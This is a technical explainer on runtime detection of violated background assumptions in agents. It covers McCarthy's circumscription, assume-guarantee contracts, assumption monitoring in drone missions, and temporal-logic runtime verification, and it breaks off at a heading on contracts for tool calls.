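# Runtime detection of violated background assumptions in deployed agents

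## What are an agent's background assumptions, and why can it not list them all?

An agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and carries them out, through motors and a gripper or through calls to software tools. Its environment is everything outside it that affects whether those actions succeed, including its tools, its users and other agents. An agent's background assumptions are all the conditions its plans and guarantees depend on, whether or not anyone has stated them. Every plan depends on some unstated conditions, such as a sensor still working, a file being where it was yesterday, or the road resembling the roads in the training data. Runtime detection means trying to notice, while the agent is running, that one of these assumptions has failed. Its methods come mostly from formal verification, control engineering and statistics, but the difficulty of listing every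 assumption first became clear in the logic-based AI of the twentieth century.

John McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) illustrates the difficulty with a rule for crossing a river by rowboat. The rule has to require oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. With enough such requirements, the rule becomes almost impossible to apply, and a reader can still think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. Part of the problem is the length of the list, because an agent that must confirm hundreds of conditions before setting out will never set out. The deeper problem is that the list has no natural end, so it would be incomplete even if the agent had unlimited time to check it.

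McCarthy illustrated this with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, without the cannibals outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. An uncooperative solver proposes walking to a bridge, because the puzzle does not exclude one. When told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter. When shown the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak, and then that a sea monster might swallow it. Nothing he suggests contradicts the text. Most people leave out the bridge, the leak and the monster without considering them, and McCarthy wanted a form of reasoning that would do the same.

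### Assuming that nothing is wrong

His answer, circumscription, replaces the long list of preconditions with a single one: the boat will cross the river unless something prevents it. The reasoner then conjectures that the only things preventing it are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand. Write F(P) for the known facts, with P standing for the predicate "prevents the action". Circumscribing P means accepting the following formula for every predicate Φ that one can put in P's place:

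F(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

The left-hand side holds when Φ fits the known facts as well as P does and applies only to things that P applies to. If so, P applies only to things that Φ applies to, which is the right-hand side. The formula therefore shrinks "prevents" to the smallest extent the facts allow.

McCarthy applied this to a program that has to move one toy block onto another. The program's facts include three possible obstacles: one of the objects is not a block, something is sitting on one of them, or the block to be moved is too heavy. Circumscription yields the conjecture that nothing else can prevent the move. The program then tries the most favourable Φ, the one that is false of everything, and the formula reduces to three conditions: both objects are blocks, both have clear tops, and the first is not too heavy. If these hold, the program concludes that nothing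 prevents the move, and it has its plan. If someone has glued the first block down, the derivation still goes through, because F contains no fact about glue, but its conclusion is false. McCarthy wrote that the truth of the conjecture depends on how good the program was at finding all the relevant statements.

Under circumscription, unlike in ordinary logic, a new fact can cancel an old conclusion, so a reasoner that learns of a leak no longer infers that the boat is usable. An agent needs this ability, but it also needs to find the leak, and circumscription provides no mechanism for that. McCarthy observed that a cautious program might look for further facts before acting on its plan, and he left it to domain-specific heuristics to determine when to withdraw a circumscription. He remarked that someone solving a puzzle can take the result of circumscription as settled, but someone standing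 on a real river bank would treat it only as a hypothesis.

McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, generalized the idea with a predicate *ab*, for "abnormal". A bird flies unless it is abnormal in the respect that bears on flying, as ostriches and penguins are, and the reasoner assumes as little abnormality as the facts permit. Every object is odd in some way, so McCarthy distinguished the respects in which an object can be abnormal. Strange plumage therefore does not stop the reasoner from concluding that a bird flies. With this predicate, the axioms can allow for exceptions that nobody has named. They do not settle how a program should know what to circumscribe, and McCarthy called his own suggestion, an explicit list in a "policy" database, somewhat unsatisfactory.

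In 2001, Michael Thielscher agreed that an agent has to assume by default that there are no abnormal obstacles, but noted that straightforward minimisation of abnormality produces anomalous models, which are accounts of events that fit the axioms but that no sensible person would accept. Suppose a thief takes the oars and the owner then tries to row. In one account the theft succeeds and the rowing fails, while in another the theft inexplicably fails and the rowing succeeds. Each contains one abnormality, so counting abnormalities gives no reason to prefer the first. This matters for detection because an agent that sees a failure has to decide which of its assumptions to blame.

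Another approach is to count outcomes without listing their causes. In *A Statistical Solution to the Qualification Problem*, Tenenberg and Weber suppose that the agent records how often an action succeeds when certain preconditions hold just before it. If 97 of 100 river crossings with oars on board succeed, the 3% failure rate covers leaks, monsters and every other cause without naming them. McCarthy had objected to using probabilities because nobody can define the full set of possibilities needed to assign a probability to a bridge or a sea monster. Success counts seem to avoid that objection because they need only two outcomes, success and failure. However, they add a new background assumption, that the river tomorrow will resemble the river where the agent collected its statistics.

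Agents built on large language models (LLMs) plan without written axioms but still run into the same problem, and they err in two opposite directions. *ProRAC* (2025), a study of how LLMs reason about actions, reports cases in which a model overlooks that an action's preconditions already hold, or invents extra ones, and so rejects an action it could have carried out. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark for executable plans, examines the opposite error, in which a plan meets every explicit precondition but fails through changes that no precondition mentions. For example, contamination can spread unnoticed during cooking, so that the agent serves an unsafe dish. Between 29% and 56% of the plans contained such latent failures, and even the best models produced error-free plans in fewer than 20% of tasks. *SIMMER* deliberately targets these failures, so its figures do not estimate how often they occur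 in ordinary use, but they do show that satisfying the written preconditions is weak evidence that a plan will work.

### An exact definition

Engineers who prove things about machines meet the qualification problem in another form. The newsletter Computer Things points out that nobody can prove that the sorting program mergesort always returns a sorted list, because someone might kick the computer before it finishes. But one can prove that if mergesort returns, the list is sorted. That condition is an assumption, and *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) precisely defines assumptions for cyber-physical systems, which are machines such as cars and drones in which software controls a physical process.

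Their definition uses four ingredients. There is a real system w and the environment e in which it operates. On the designer's side there is a model m of the system, and a set of offline artifacts x, such as training data, calibration logs or a pre-trained neural network. A configuration u = (w, e, m, x) puts the four together. An assumption A is a predicate that is true or false of each configuration, and it must be both satisfiable and falsifiable: some configurations make it true and some make it false. Its role appears in one implication:

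(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". The first part is the claim that the model and its data satisfy an abstract guarantee Ĝ, which a theorem or a model-checking tool can establish without reference to any physical machine. The second is the claim that the assumption holds for this particular pairing of model and world. Together they imply that the real system satisfies the operational guarantee G in its real environment. For example, the assumption of no distribution shift involves all four ingredients, because it requires the observations that w produces in e to follow the same distribution as the data x on which the designers trained and calibrated m. If that assumption fails, a statistical safety bound computed from x may still be mathematically correct, but it can't be trusted on the road.

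If A is false, the implication from A to G leaves open whether G is true. A leaking boat, for example, sometimes still crosses the river. What Li and colleagues call a necessary condition for a guarantee is necessary to the argument, but not always to the outcome. A correct alarm therefore means that the reason for expecting success is gone, not that the agent will fail. For the implication to hold, A must also contain everything the step from model to world requires. If a designer lists seven assumptions and the step needs an eighth, G can be false even though the proof is sound and all seven hold. This is McCarthy's problem again, since nobody can show that the list is complete.

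### Which assumptions engineers write down

Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 to find out which assumptions researchers state: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, the study of checks and recovery mechanisms for systems in operation. They collected passages by looking for "assume", "given", "provided that" and similar phrases, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They then labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 tags, revising the tags until new cases fitted easily, and grouped the tags into four categories. Because one assumption can carry several tags, the shares below are of the 637 tag assignments, not the 423 assumptions.

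| Category | What it contains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | How the designer abstracted the system (35.5%), whether the model is valid (14.3%), properties and architecture of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Supporting tools and priors such as simulators or risk maps (10.0%), environment and other agents (7.1%), human behaviour, faults and tampering | 19.0% |
| Physical | Permitted starting and operating states (6.0%), physical dynamics, actuator limits, timing | 18.7% |
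| Interface and estimation | Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common guarantee, at 27% of guarantee tags, and many of the safety claims hold only if the system starts inside a declared region. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety guarantees than of those supporting feasibility or performance guarantees, although missing an obstacle can obviously make a vehicle unsafe. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare, and most concerned properties fixed in training, such as a limit on how sharply the output may change with the input.

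Some of these gaps probably result partly from the survey's method. It left out research on human interaction, real-time scheduling and security, which partly explains the low counts for people, timing and tampering. The survey also warns that "abstraction" may have become a catch-all that absorbed assumptions about sensing and perception, and that page limits may keep researchers from printing conditions they know about. The catch-all is also a problem for runtime detection. If a camera's reliability in low sun appears only as part of "the model is valid", a monitor (a program that reads the agent's record of events and reports whether a condition holds) has nothing specific to check.

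The survey also excluded statements that nothing could falsify, such as the assumption that the environment "behaves reasonably". This is right under the survey's definition, because a monitor cannot detect a violation that cannot occur. But "behaves reasonably" is an engineer's way of saying "unless something prevents it", and it stands for every condition the writer could not list. Removing it leaves a set of checkable predicates, but the system still depends on the unlisted conditions as much as before.

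### Four cases

For detection, it matters whether anyone has stated an assumption and whether anything checks it. Some assumptions are both stated and checked. Li and colleagues cite a controller by Yang and Ozay whose safety proof requires that at most k measurements go missing in every window of m, and a simple counter on the sensor feed could check this condition at runtime. Other assumptions are stated but not checked, as when a paper specifies the starting region for its safety proof but the vehicle sets off without checking that it is inside that region. Assume-guarantee contracts, which specify what a component requires of its environment and what it guarantees in return, deal with assumptions that someone has stated.

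Many more assumptions are unstated but known to someone. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), an evaluation of how agents handle what users leave unsaid, has several examples. Asked for help with captions, most agents at once changed the settings on the user's iPhone without checking which device was playing the film. Asked to help a user focus while reading, agents switched off background sound the user had chosen and failed to restore it afterwards. The evaluation concentrates on failures where the agent could have found the missing information through actions available to it.

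The last case covers assumptions that are neither stated nor thought of. Nobody can give a current example, because naming an assumption moves it into another case, and past examples are visible only in hindsight. The classification also depends on whom one asks. The program's author had not thought of the glue under the toy block, but whoever applied it knew it was there. Logicians have formal theories of unawareness for agents in the author's position. In practice, asking more people can shrink this group of assumptions, but no one can verify that it is empty.

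### The vocabulary of detection

Suppose the rower assumes that the hull does not leak, and installs a gauge that measures the depth of water in it and sounds an alarm above three centimetres. The depth is the test statistic, the number that the detector compares with its threshold. If spray sets off the alarm when the hull is not leaking, that is a false alarm, and the false alarm rate is how often this happens when the assumption holds. If the hull leaks and the alarm does not sound, that is a missed violation. If the leak also keeps the rower from reaching the other bank, and nothing has reported it, the run is a silent failure. Raising the threshold to five centimetres causes fewer false alarms but more missed violations, and lowering it does the reverse.

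A detector's power is the probability that its alarm sounds when the assumption has failed in a given way, so it varies with the kind of failure. The gauge may have a power of 95% against a coin-sized hole and much less against a slow seep, and it is useless against a cracked rowlock. Nobody can calculate a detector's power against a kind of failure that nobody has described.

When violations are rare, even a detector with high power can give mostly false alarms. Suppose the hull leaks on one crossing in 1,000, and the gauge has a power of 95% and a false alarm rate of 2% per crossing. In 100,000 crossings there will be about 95 true alarms and about 1,998 false ones caused by spray, so only roughly one alarm in 22 will indicate a leak.

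Detection delay is the time between when an assumption fails and when the alarm goes off. A slow leak may take ten minutes to reach the three centimetres that set off the gauge, and whether that is acceptable depends on the river. If the rower passes the point of no return after six minutes, the alarm comes too late, but a tester who checks only whether the gauge went off would record a success.

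## What does an assume-guarantee contract state, and what does it leave unstated?

Pairing assumptions with guarantees in a contract comes from software engineering, where Bertrand Meyer popularised Design by Contract, in which a caller must meet a routine's precondition and the routine must then satisfy its postcondition. Machines that run continuously need a broader notion because they must behave properly over time, not just return one result. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) therefore bases contracts on whole behaviours, and *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) unites this and several rival approaches in one theory.

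Benveniste and colleagues had a partly commercial motive. Carmakers assemble subsystems from many suppliers, and they trace recurrent failures to incomplete descriptions of the conditions under which a supplier's part will have to work. These descriptions may omit failure rates or interference through shared resources, for example. A contract requires someone to write such conditions down and establishes who is responsible for each.

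### The definition

A behaviour is one complete history of all the variables of interest, including those the component cannot control. A component M is the set of behaviours it allows, and so is an environment E. Running them together leaves only the behaviours that both allow. A contract C = (A, G) is a pair of such sets, A for the assumption and G for the guarantee. The lecture slides of Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), *Contract Theories*, give the two conditions:

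E is a valid environment for C if E ⊆ A.

M implements C if A ∩ M ⊆ G.

The second condition means that every behaviour of M lies either in G or outside A.

Suppose the rower fits an electric pump to keep the hull dry. Water can enter fast, slowly or not at all, and the hull can stay dry or flood, so there are six possible behaviours. The pump's contract assumes that water never enters fast and guarantees that the hull stays dry.

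| Inflow | Hull stays dry | Hull floods |
|---|---|---|
| None | in A, in G | in A, not in G |
| Slow | in A, in G | in A, not in G |
| Fast | outside A, in G | outside A, not in G |

A pump does not control how badly the boat leaks, so every pump has to allow all three inflows. An ordinary pump keeps up with a slow leak but not a fast one, and it implements the contract because the boat floods only in behaviour outside A. A pump with a seized motor does not implement the contract, because the boat floods even under a slow leak. A hull with worn seams that only ever leaks slowly is a valid environment, but a hull that might split open is not, even if it stays in one piece on today's crossing.

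Whether an environment is valid for a contract depends on everything the environment might do, but a monitor sees only a single trace. Benveniste and colleagues describe an observer for a contract as a pair of tests, one for the environment and one for the component. If the first test returns "false", the environment is invalid, and if the second does, the component does not implement the contract, but any other result is inconclusive.

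A contract is consistent if some component implements it, and compatible if some environment is valid for it. (The empty set meets both conditions trivially, so it is excluded.) The pump's contract is consistent because the ordinary pump implements it, and compatible because the hull with worn seams is valid. If one engineer required a dry hull and another required ballast water in it, G would be empty and no pump could satisfy it, so the contract would be inconsistent. If the contract assumed both that no water ever enters and that water always flows through the pump to cool it, A would be empty and the contract would be incompatible. These checks catch contradictions within the contract, but compatibility shows only that some possible boat satisfies the assumptions, not that the actual boat does.

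### Refinement and composition

Enlarging G to include every behaviour outside A simplifies the remaining definitions without changing which pumps implement the contract. Contracts in this form are called saturated. In the example, the saturated guarantee is "the hull stays dry or water enters fast".

A contract C′ refines C if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, that is, if A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G. A contract for a stronger pump, which guarantees a dry hull at any inflow, refines the original, so the boatbuilder can fit that pump wherever the plans call for the ordinary one.

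Composition produces a contract for two components working together. The joint guarantee is G₁ ∩ G₂, and the joint assumption is the largest set A for which A ∩ G₂ ⊆ A₁ and A ∩ G₁ ⊆ A₂. In words, the outside world together with one component's guarantee must deliver what the other component assumes. The solution is:

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

Suppose the pump also assumes a power supply, and the battery guarantees power as long as the temperature stays above freezing. The boatbuilder then no longer has to assume power, because the battery guarantees it under that condition. A dead battery on a warm day falls under the second part of the formula because it breaks the battery's guarantee, so the battery maker is at fault, not the environment. The pump and battery together still assume that water enters slowly, if at all, and that the temperature stays above freezing. No component guarantees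 either condition, so the environment must satisfy both.

Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2024), in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, applied this scheme to a simulated car driven on a highway by an off-the-shelf AI agent. The control component has to brake when the car ahead is too close, but it receives only estimated positions. The perception contract limits the estimation error to 2 metres, and the control component subtracts 2 metres from the estimated gap. They also wrote contracts for the environment, including the other drivers, as if it were another component, although nobody builds the environment or can make it comply. When a simulation violates one of these contracts, they consider whether the contract was too strict for realistic traffic, whether a constant in the model was wrong, or whether another vehicle did something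 dangerous that they had deliberately excluded, in which case they accept the result.

Engineers also combine several contracts for one component, such as one about timing and one about temperature. The combined assumption is A₁ ∪ A₂, which fails only if both assumptions fail. Benveniste and colleagues call the combined contract inadequate in practice when the original contracts concern different variables. Checking only the combined assumption would miss overheating while the timing assumption still held, so a monitor needs to check each assumption separately.

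### When the assumption fails

If water enters fast, the behaviour lies outside A, so the pump satisfies its contract whether or not the hull floods. It would satisfy the contract even if it reversed during a fast leak and drew in more river water. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. An implication is true whenever its first part is false.

This is the right rule for assigning blame. *Design by contract* illustrates it with a client who must provide at least one hectare of land and a contractor who must build a three-storey building on it for at most a million francs. If the client provides no land, or too little, the contractor need not do anything. Holding the contractor liable would be unreasonable, as would holding the pump maker liable for a split hull. But the client still has no building, and the rower is still sinking even though the split hull correctly counts as an invalid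 environment under the contract.

An obvious repair is to extend the guarantee so that the pump must keep the hull dry if A holds and sound an alarm if A fails. The reversing pump then no longer passes unless it also sounds the alarm. The new guarantee depends on a working flow meter and a working horn, which is a further assumption. A larger limitation is that the repair covers only the A that someone wrote down. Suppose weed blocks the outlet hose during a slow leak. The inflow is within the agreed limit, so the alarm does not sound while the hull fills. The pump has now broken its contract as written, and its maker takes the blame for a blockage that nobody thought to include in the assumptions.

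A formula can also depend on conditions that the contract doesn't state. Goyal and colleagues compute the braking distance as v²/(2 × 4.6), where v is the car's speed in metres per second and 4.6 m/s² is its maximum braking. They describe the 4.6 as an average "eyeballed" from the literature. At 25 m/s the formula gives 68 metres. On ice, with braking of perhaps 2 m/s², the car would need 156 metres, so it could start to brake too late while still meeting its contract. Their definition of a crash is also limited to collisions with a vehicle ahead while both vehicles keep to their lanes.

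Monitoring the guarantee as well as the assumption would help in both cases. A gauge in the hull would show the water rising, no matter what had blocked the hose, and a crash monitor would detect the collision on ice, but only after it happened. This approach works only where someone can observe whether the goal has been met, which is often impossible.

### A drone that searches for a missing person

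Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues studied a case of this kind in *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification* (2022). Their drones use temporal task planning, in which an engineer describes a mission in a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and an algorithm constructs a controller that provably carries it out under certain assumptions. The algorithm works only with a discrete model of the world, so the engineer divides the terrain into cells and replaces continuous flight with events: a command to go to a cell, a report of arrival, a request to look for the person, and an answer.

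The mission now exists in two versions. The engineer wants "A_RW implies G_RW", where A_RW stands for the assumptions about the real world and G_RW for the real goal. The algorithm solves "A_D implies G_D", in which both parts concern only cells and events. To get from one to the other takes a chain:

A_RW ⇒ A_D ⇒ G_D ⇒ G_RW

The algorithm proves only the middle link. The first link requires that the discrete assumptions hold whenever the real-world assumptions, A_RW, hold. The last requires that achieving the discrete goal also achieves the real-world goal. Gorostiaga and colleagues call these two implications and A_RW implicit assumptions.

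In the companion paper *Assumption Monitoring Using Runtime Verification for UAV Temporal Task Plan Executions*, Zudaire, Gorostiaga and colleagues (2021) work through the bridge for a drone searching for a person. The drone's sensor detects anyone within a distance d_S. The drone passes each cell's centre with a tracking error of at most d_T, and every point of the terrain lies within d of some centre. If d ≤ d_S − d_T, the search cannot miss anyone, because the drone comes within d_T + d of every person, which is no more than d_S. With a sensor range of 5 metres and a tracking error of 1 metre, the centres may be up to 4 metres from the points they cover. If wind then pushes the tracking error to 3 metres, a person could be 7 metres away when the drone passes, out of the sensor's range. The controller would still receive its arrival report and count the cell as visited.

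The discrete model contains three assumptions of its own. The drone must eventually reach any cell it is commanded to go to, no arrival at another cell may be reported first, and the sensor must answer each request correctly before the drone leaves the cell. None of these assumptions covers wind or camera angle.

Suppose the drone banks while taking a photo, and the picture misses the part of a cell where the missing person is. The drone visits every cell, finds nobody and finishes. G_RW is false because the drone has not found the person. A_RW is also false, so the implication the engineer asked for is vacuously true. Gorostiaga and colleagues call this a silent mission failure, because the user cannot tell whether the goal was met or an assumption was broken. The searchers may conclude that the person is somewhere else. Monitoring G_RW directly would require knowing where the person is.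 But if a monitor reports the bad photo, the searchers know that the negative result is inconclusive and can send the drone back to that cell.

For the search mission, the team monitored the assumptions that the drone never enters a no-fly zone and that each photo covers its whole cell. If the drone entered a no-fly zone, the monitor also computed how far inside it was. The monitor could not measure coverage directly, so it checked a stricter condition, which required the drone to be within one metre of its target and high enough, with roll and pitch each below 0.0523 radians (about 3 degrees). At the planned height of 8.5 metres, a 3-degree tilt shifts the centre of the picture by about 45 centimetres, and each cell is 4 metres across. The conditions had to hold from the photo command until the camera responded, because a cheap camera can take several seconds. The monitor also smoothed the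 position readings to reduce noise.

The condition is stricter than coverage, so a violation does not prove that the photo missed any ground. The check also depends on how its conditions are written. The simplified listing by Zudaire and colleagues requires a height above 8 metres but, as printed, bounds the tilt in only one direction. The later listing by Gorostiaga and colleagues bounds the tilt in both directions but requires only a height above zero, which any airborne drone satisfies. Neither version checks that the person stays in place, although the mission's mathematics treats the person's location as a constant. Someone who walked from an unsearched cell into a searched one could escape detection while both monitored assumptions held.

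The team flew this mission with a real quadcopter, the small commercial Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, carrying a Raspberry Pi Zero W to log data. Limited battery life kept the search to 116 locations. The monitor ran on the logs after the flights, used at most about 13.4 megabytes of memory, and found violations of the assumptions. The team does not report how many violations it found or how often it was wrong, so the flights show that such monitoring is practical on cheap hardware but not how accurate it is.

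### A patrol in rising wind

In the second mission, the monitor ran during the flight and influenced it. A fixed-wing aircraft had to patrol three locations, A, B and C, in that order, while avoiding no-fly zones. The route planner ignored wind and assumed turns of constant radius, which means constant speed over the ground. The monitor predicted the aircraft's path by running a simulation with a simplified model of the aircraft and a copy of its guidance algorithm. It continually re-estimated one parameter of the model from the flight data.

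If the monitor predicted that the aircraft would reach a target zone but pass far from its centre, it issued a "nearMiss" event, and the mission plan called for the aircraft to try again immediately. If it predicted a complete miss for several moments in a row, it issued "goFailed", and the aircraft was to skip that location. If it predicted too large a deviation from the intended path, it issued "abnormalDrift", and the aircraft was to abort the mission and land. The monitor also adjusted the airspeed between 15 and 30 metres per second to keep the ground speed near 21 metres per second.

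Zudaire and colleagues tested this mission only in simulation, with over 400 cells of 50 by 50 metres, and gradually increased the wind. On the second leg from A to B, the predicted arrival error rose above 100 metres, and the system computed new trajectories until it found one that would reach B. On the first visit to C, the speed control quickly compensated for the wind. On the second visit, the wind was too strong, and the aircraft received a command to return to its launch point. In another simulated run, they let the monitor's events reach the mission controller directly. A strong headwind between C and A triggered "goFailed", so the aircraft went on to B. At B, the predicted path to C deviated too far, and "abnormalDrift" ended the mission.

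In the simulations, monitoring an assumption gave the aircraft time to respond before it missed its target, which the team claims is the advantage over monitoring the goal. But the team built the monitor with wind in mind and raised the wind to trigger it, so the simulations show only that it responds to a failure they expected.

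## How does a monitor decide that a written assumption has failed?

A program can compare a written assumption with what happens while the agent runs, which computer scientists call runtime verification. Schirmer (2025), in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, places it between testing, which covers only selected scenarios, and formal verification, which proves a property for every run of a model but scales badly to machines in the physical world. A runtime monitor checks the real system rather than a model, but only for the current run.

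The monitor receives a stream of events, such as a reading of electrical current every second or a tool call with its arguments. For each event, a short routine checks which of a fixed set of elementary statements are true, such as "the current is below 5 amps" or "a reply has arrived". The monitor then applies a formula that relates these statements over time and returns a verdict after every event.

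### From a formula to an automaton

The formula is usually written in temporal logic, which adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". "Always p" means that p holds at every step from now on. "Eventually p" means that p holds now or at some later step. "p until q" means that q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it. Schirmer uses these operators to express the requirement that a flight pass waypoint A, then B, and end at G: not at B until at A, not at G until at B, and eventually at G.

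Software can translate such a formula into an automaton. *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes by Bollig (2026), defines a monitor as an automaton with a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule that gives the next state for each event, and an output attached to each state. The formula "not at B until at A" needs three states. The monitor starts in a state whose output is "undecided" and stays there while the aircraft is at neither waypoint. If the aircraft reaches A, the monitor moves to a state whose output is "true". If the aircraft reaches B first, the monitor moves to a state whose output is "false". It never leaves either of these two states. The monitor doesn't store past events, because its current state and the next event are enough to determine its next output.

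The automaton can be very large. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) gives its worst-case size as double exponential, with the number of states growing like 2^(2ⁿ) for a formula of length n. Many tools therefore use formula progression, which keeps only the part of the formula that the run still has to satisfy and rewrites it after each event. In the waypoint example, the formula stays the same while the aircraft is at neither waypoint, becomes "true" if the aircraft reaches A first, and becomes "false" if it reaches B first.

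Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) used a proof assistant to prove, in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, that formula progression finds every verdict as soon as the events settle it, provided that the monitor recognises when the remaining formula has become trivially true or false. This can be hard to recognise. For example, "Eventually the valve is open, or eventually it is not open" is true before anything happens, although neither half is settled on its own. A monitor that is weak at simplifying formulas may therefore raise an alarm later than necessary, but it will not raise a wrong one.

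### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A monitor judges a run that is still going on, so it needs four verdicts instead of just "true" and "false". A condition is permanently true if it holds however the run continues, and permanently false if no continuation can satisfy it. Otherwise, it is currently true if it would hold if the run stopped now, and currently false if it would not. Bollig proves that a permanent verdict never changes, whereas current verdicts can switch back and forth, so only "permanently false" establishes that an assumption has failed.

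| Assumption | Verdict at the start | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| The current is always below 5 amps | Currently true | A reading of 5 amps or more makes it permanently false |
| A reply eventually comes | Currently false | A reply makes it permanently true |
| A reply comes within 3 seconds | Currently false | A reply in time makes it permanently true; 3 seconds of silence make it permanently false |
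| Every request eventually gets a reply | Currently true | An open request makes it currently false; answering all open requests makes it currently true again |

The first assumption is a safety property, which means that every violation shows up after finitely many events. The second is a co-safety property, which a finite run can confirm but not refute, since the reply may still come after an hour of silence. One of the assumptions in the drone search also had this form, because it required the drone to eventually reach any cell it is commanded to go to. If the assumption is taken literally, a monitor could never report that it had failed, even if strong wind kept the drone from reaching the cell.

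Adding a deadline solves this problem. In one of Schirmer's aircraft examples, the altitude must increase within three seconds of a command to climb. But the engineer has to choose the deadline, and adding it makes the assumption stronger. If replies are due within three seconds, one that arrives after 3.1 seconds sets off the alarm. A deadline of a minute would avoid that false alarm, but a dead connection could then go unnoticed for a minute.

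### Which conditions are monitorable?

Bollig calls a condition monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation of the run would lead to a permanent verdict. "Every request eventually gets a reply" is not monitorable, because any finite run can continue with every request answered or with one never answered. Amjad and colleagues conclude that no monitor will ever be useful for this condition. That is true of permanent verdicts, but an operator can still learn from a "currently false" verdict that a request is open, and if the run has a definite end, the last current verdict becomes final.

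Researchers disagree about what "monitorable" should mean. Amjad and colleagues compare several definitions, the weakest of which requires only that at least one finite run leads to a permanent verdict. For example, the condition "the second event is a heartbeat signal, or heartbeats keep recurring forever" is permanently true if the second event is a heartbeat, but otherwise no later event can settle it. It is monitorable under the weakest definition but not under Bollig's.

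Both definitions of monitorability are too broad for detecting failed assumptions, because they include properties that a monitor can confirm but never refute. For example, "a reply eventually comes" is monitorable under both, but a monitor can never report that it has been violated. A monitor can raise an alarm for every violation only if the assumption is a safety property.

A monitor can reach more verdicts if it has a model of the system. In one of Bollig's examples, a system emits either an error or a recovery signal, and after that only normal events. A monitor with this model can confirm "no error ever occurs" as soon as it receives the recovery signal. Without the model, it could never confirm this, because an error could still occur later. However, the model is another background assumption, and if it is wrong, the confirmation may be wrong too.

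### Measuring the margin

A monitor for the 5-amp limit returns the same verdict, "currently true", at 1 amp and at 4.99 amps. Quantitative monitoring replaces the truth value with a number, the margin by which the condition holds or fails. For a reading of x amps, the margin is 5 − x. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the run so far, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. A negative result for the 5-amp limit means the current has exceeded it.

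Suppose a pump's motor is assumed to stay within a limit of 5 amps, and it draws 3.1, 3.8, 4.4 and then 4.7 amps. The margins are 1.9, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3. If the engineer sets a warning at a margin of 0.5, it comes with the fourth reading, while the assumption still holds. The motor may run at 4.7 amps for years, so the warning doesn't prove that the current will exceed the limit. The method also can't give advance warning of a short circuit that sends the current from 3 to 40 amps between two readings. Combining conditions requires a common scale, because margins of 0.3 amps and 2 metres can't be compared until someone decides how many metres to treat as equivalent to one amp.

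Schirmer's thesis uses a language called RTLola, which computes such quantities directly from sensor data. Once per second, one short program averages the altitude over the past second and raises an alarm if the result differs from the previous average by more than 5 metres. It needs only a fixed amount of memory because the computer can build the average from partial results. A median requires all the individual values, so Schirmer recommends computing such statistics from logs after the flight.

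### What engineers monitor in autonomous aircraft

Schirmer sorts monitored properties into levels by the part of the operation they concern. At the lowest level, a monitor checks individual components, for example that a laser rangefinder delivers at least one valid measurement per second. At the next level, it compares components, for example by checking that the acceleration readings over a second add up to the measured change in speed. For the aircraft as a whole, it might check that the aircraft has strayed no more than 10 metres from its path in the past 30 seconds. The mission level covers properties such as whether the battery still holds enough charge to reach the destination. The top level covers the rules of the operation, such as staying inside the permitted area.

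Many of these are assumptions of some other part of the system, as when a route planner assumes that the aircraft climbs when commanded.

The properties also differ in the kind of reasoning they need. Some concern order and deadlines, while others concern statistics over a period. Spatial properties, such as the requirement that an emergency landing site always lie within a kilometre, need a map. Parameterised properties apply to things that nobody can list before take-off. If every new waypoint has its own time limit, for example, the monitor has to start a timer for each one. Schirmer warns that the monitor could run out of memory if the number of timers isn't capped.

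### One model for the proof and the monitor

Deciding which conditions to monitor is easier when a proof already depends on them. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) uses one description of the environment both to verify an agent before deployment and to check afterwards whether the real environment matches that description. The agent is a cruise control with four possible inputs: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating.

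Ferrando and colleagues verified it with a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach. They first took the cautious approach of letting the four inputs occur in all 16 combinations. The model checker needed 4,906 states and about half an hour to prove that, once the car has believed the road to be safe, it will always eventually believe so again or be braking. They then assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, which reduced the proof to 1,677 states and 8 minutes 22 seconds.

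The assumptions mattered more for a second version of the agent, which was not allowed to override the driver. For this version, the property is false in the unrestricted model, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation prevents the car from braking, but true in the restricted model, which excludes such drivers. In the simulator, accelerating in unsafe conditions could cause a crash. The monitor, which the team had generated from the same description as the restricted model, logged an error at the moment of the unsafe acceleration, after which the proof no longer covered the car.

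Using one description removes the risk that someone updates the proof's assumptions and forgets the monitor's. But it doesn't ensure that the two translations agree, and Ferrando and colleagues left that proof to future work. The monitor also checks only the agent's processed inputs, not the road itself, so if a faulty sensor reports that it is safe to accelerate, both assumptions can appear to hold.

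### Contracts for tool calls

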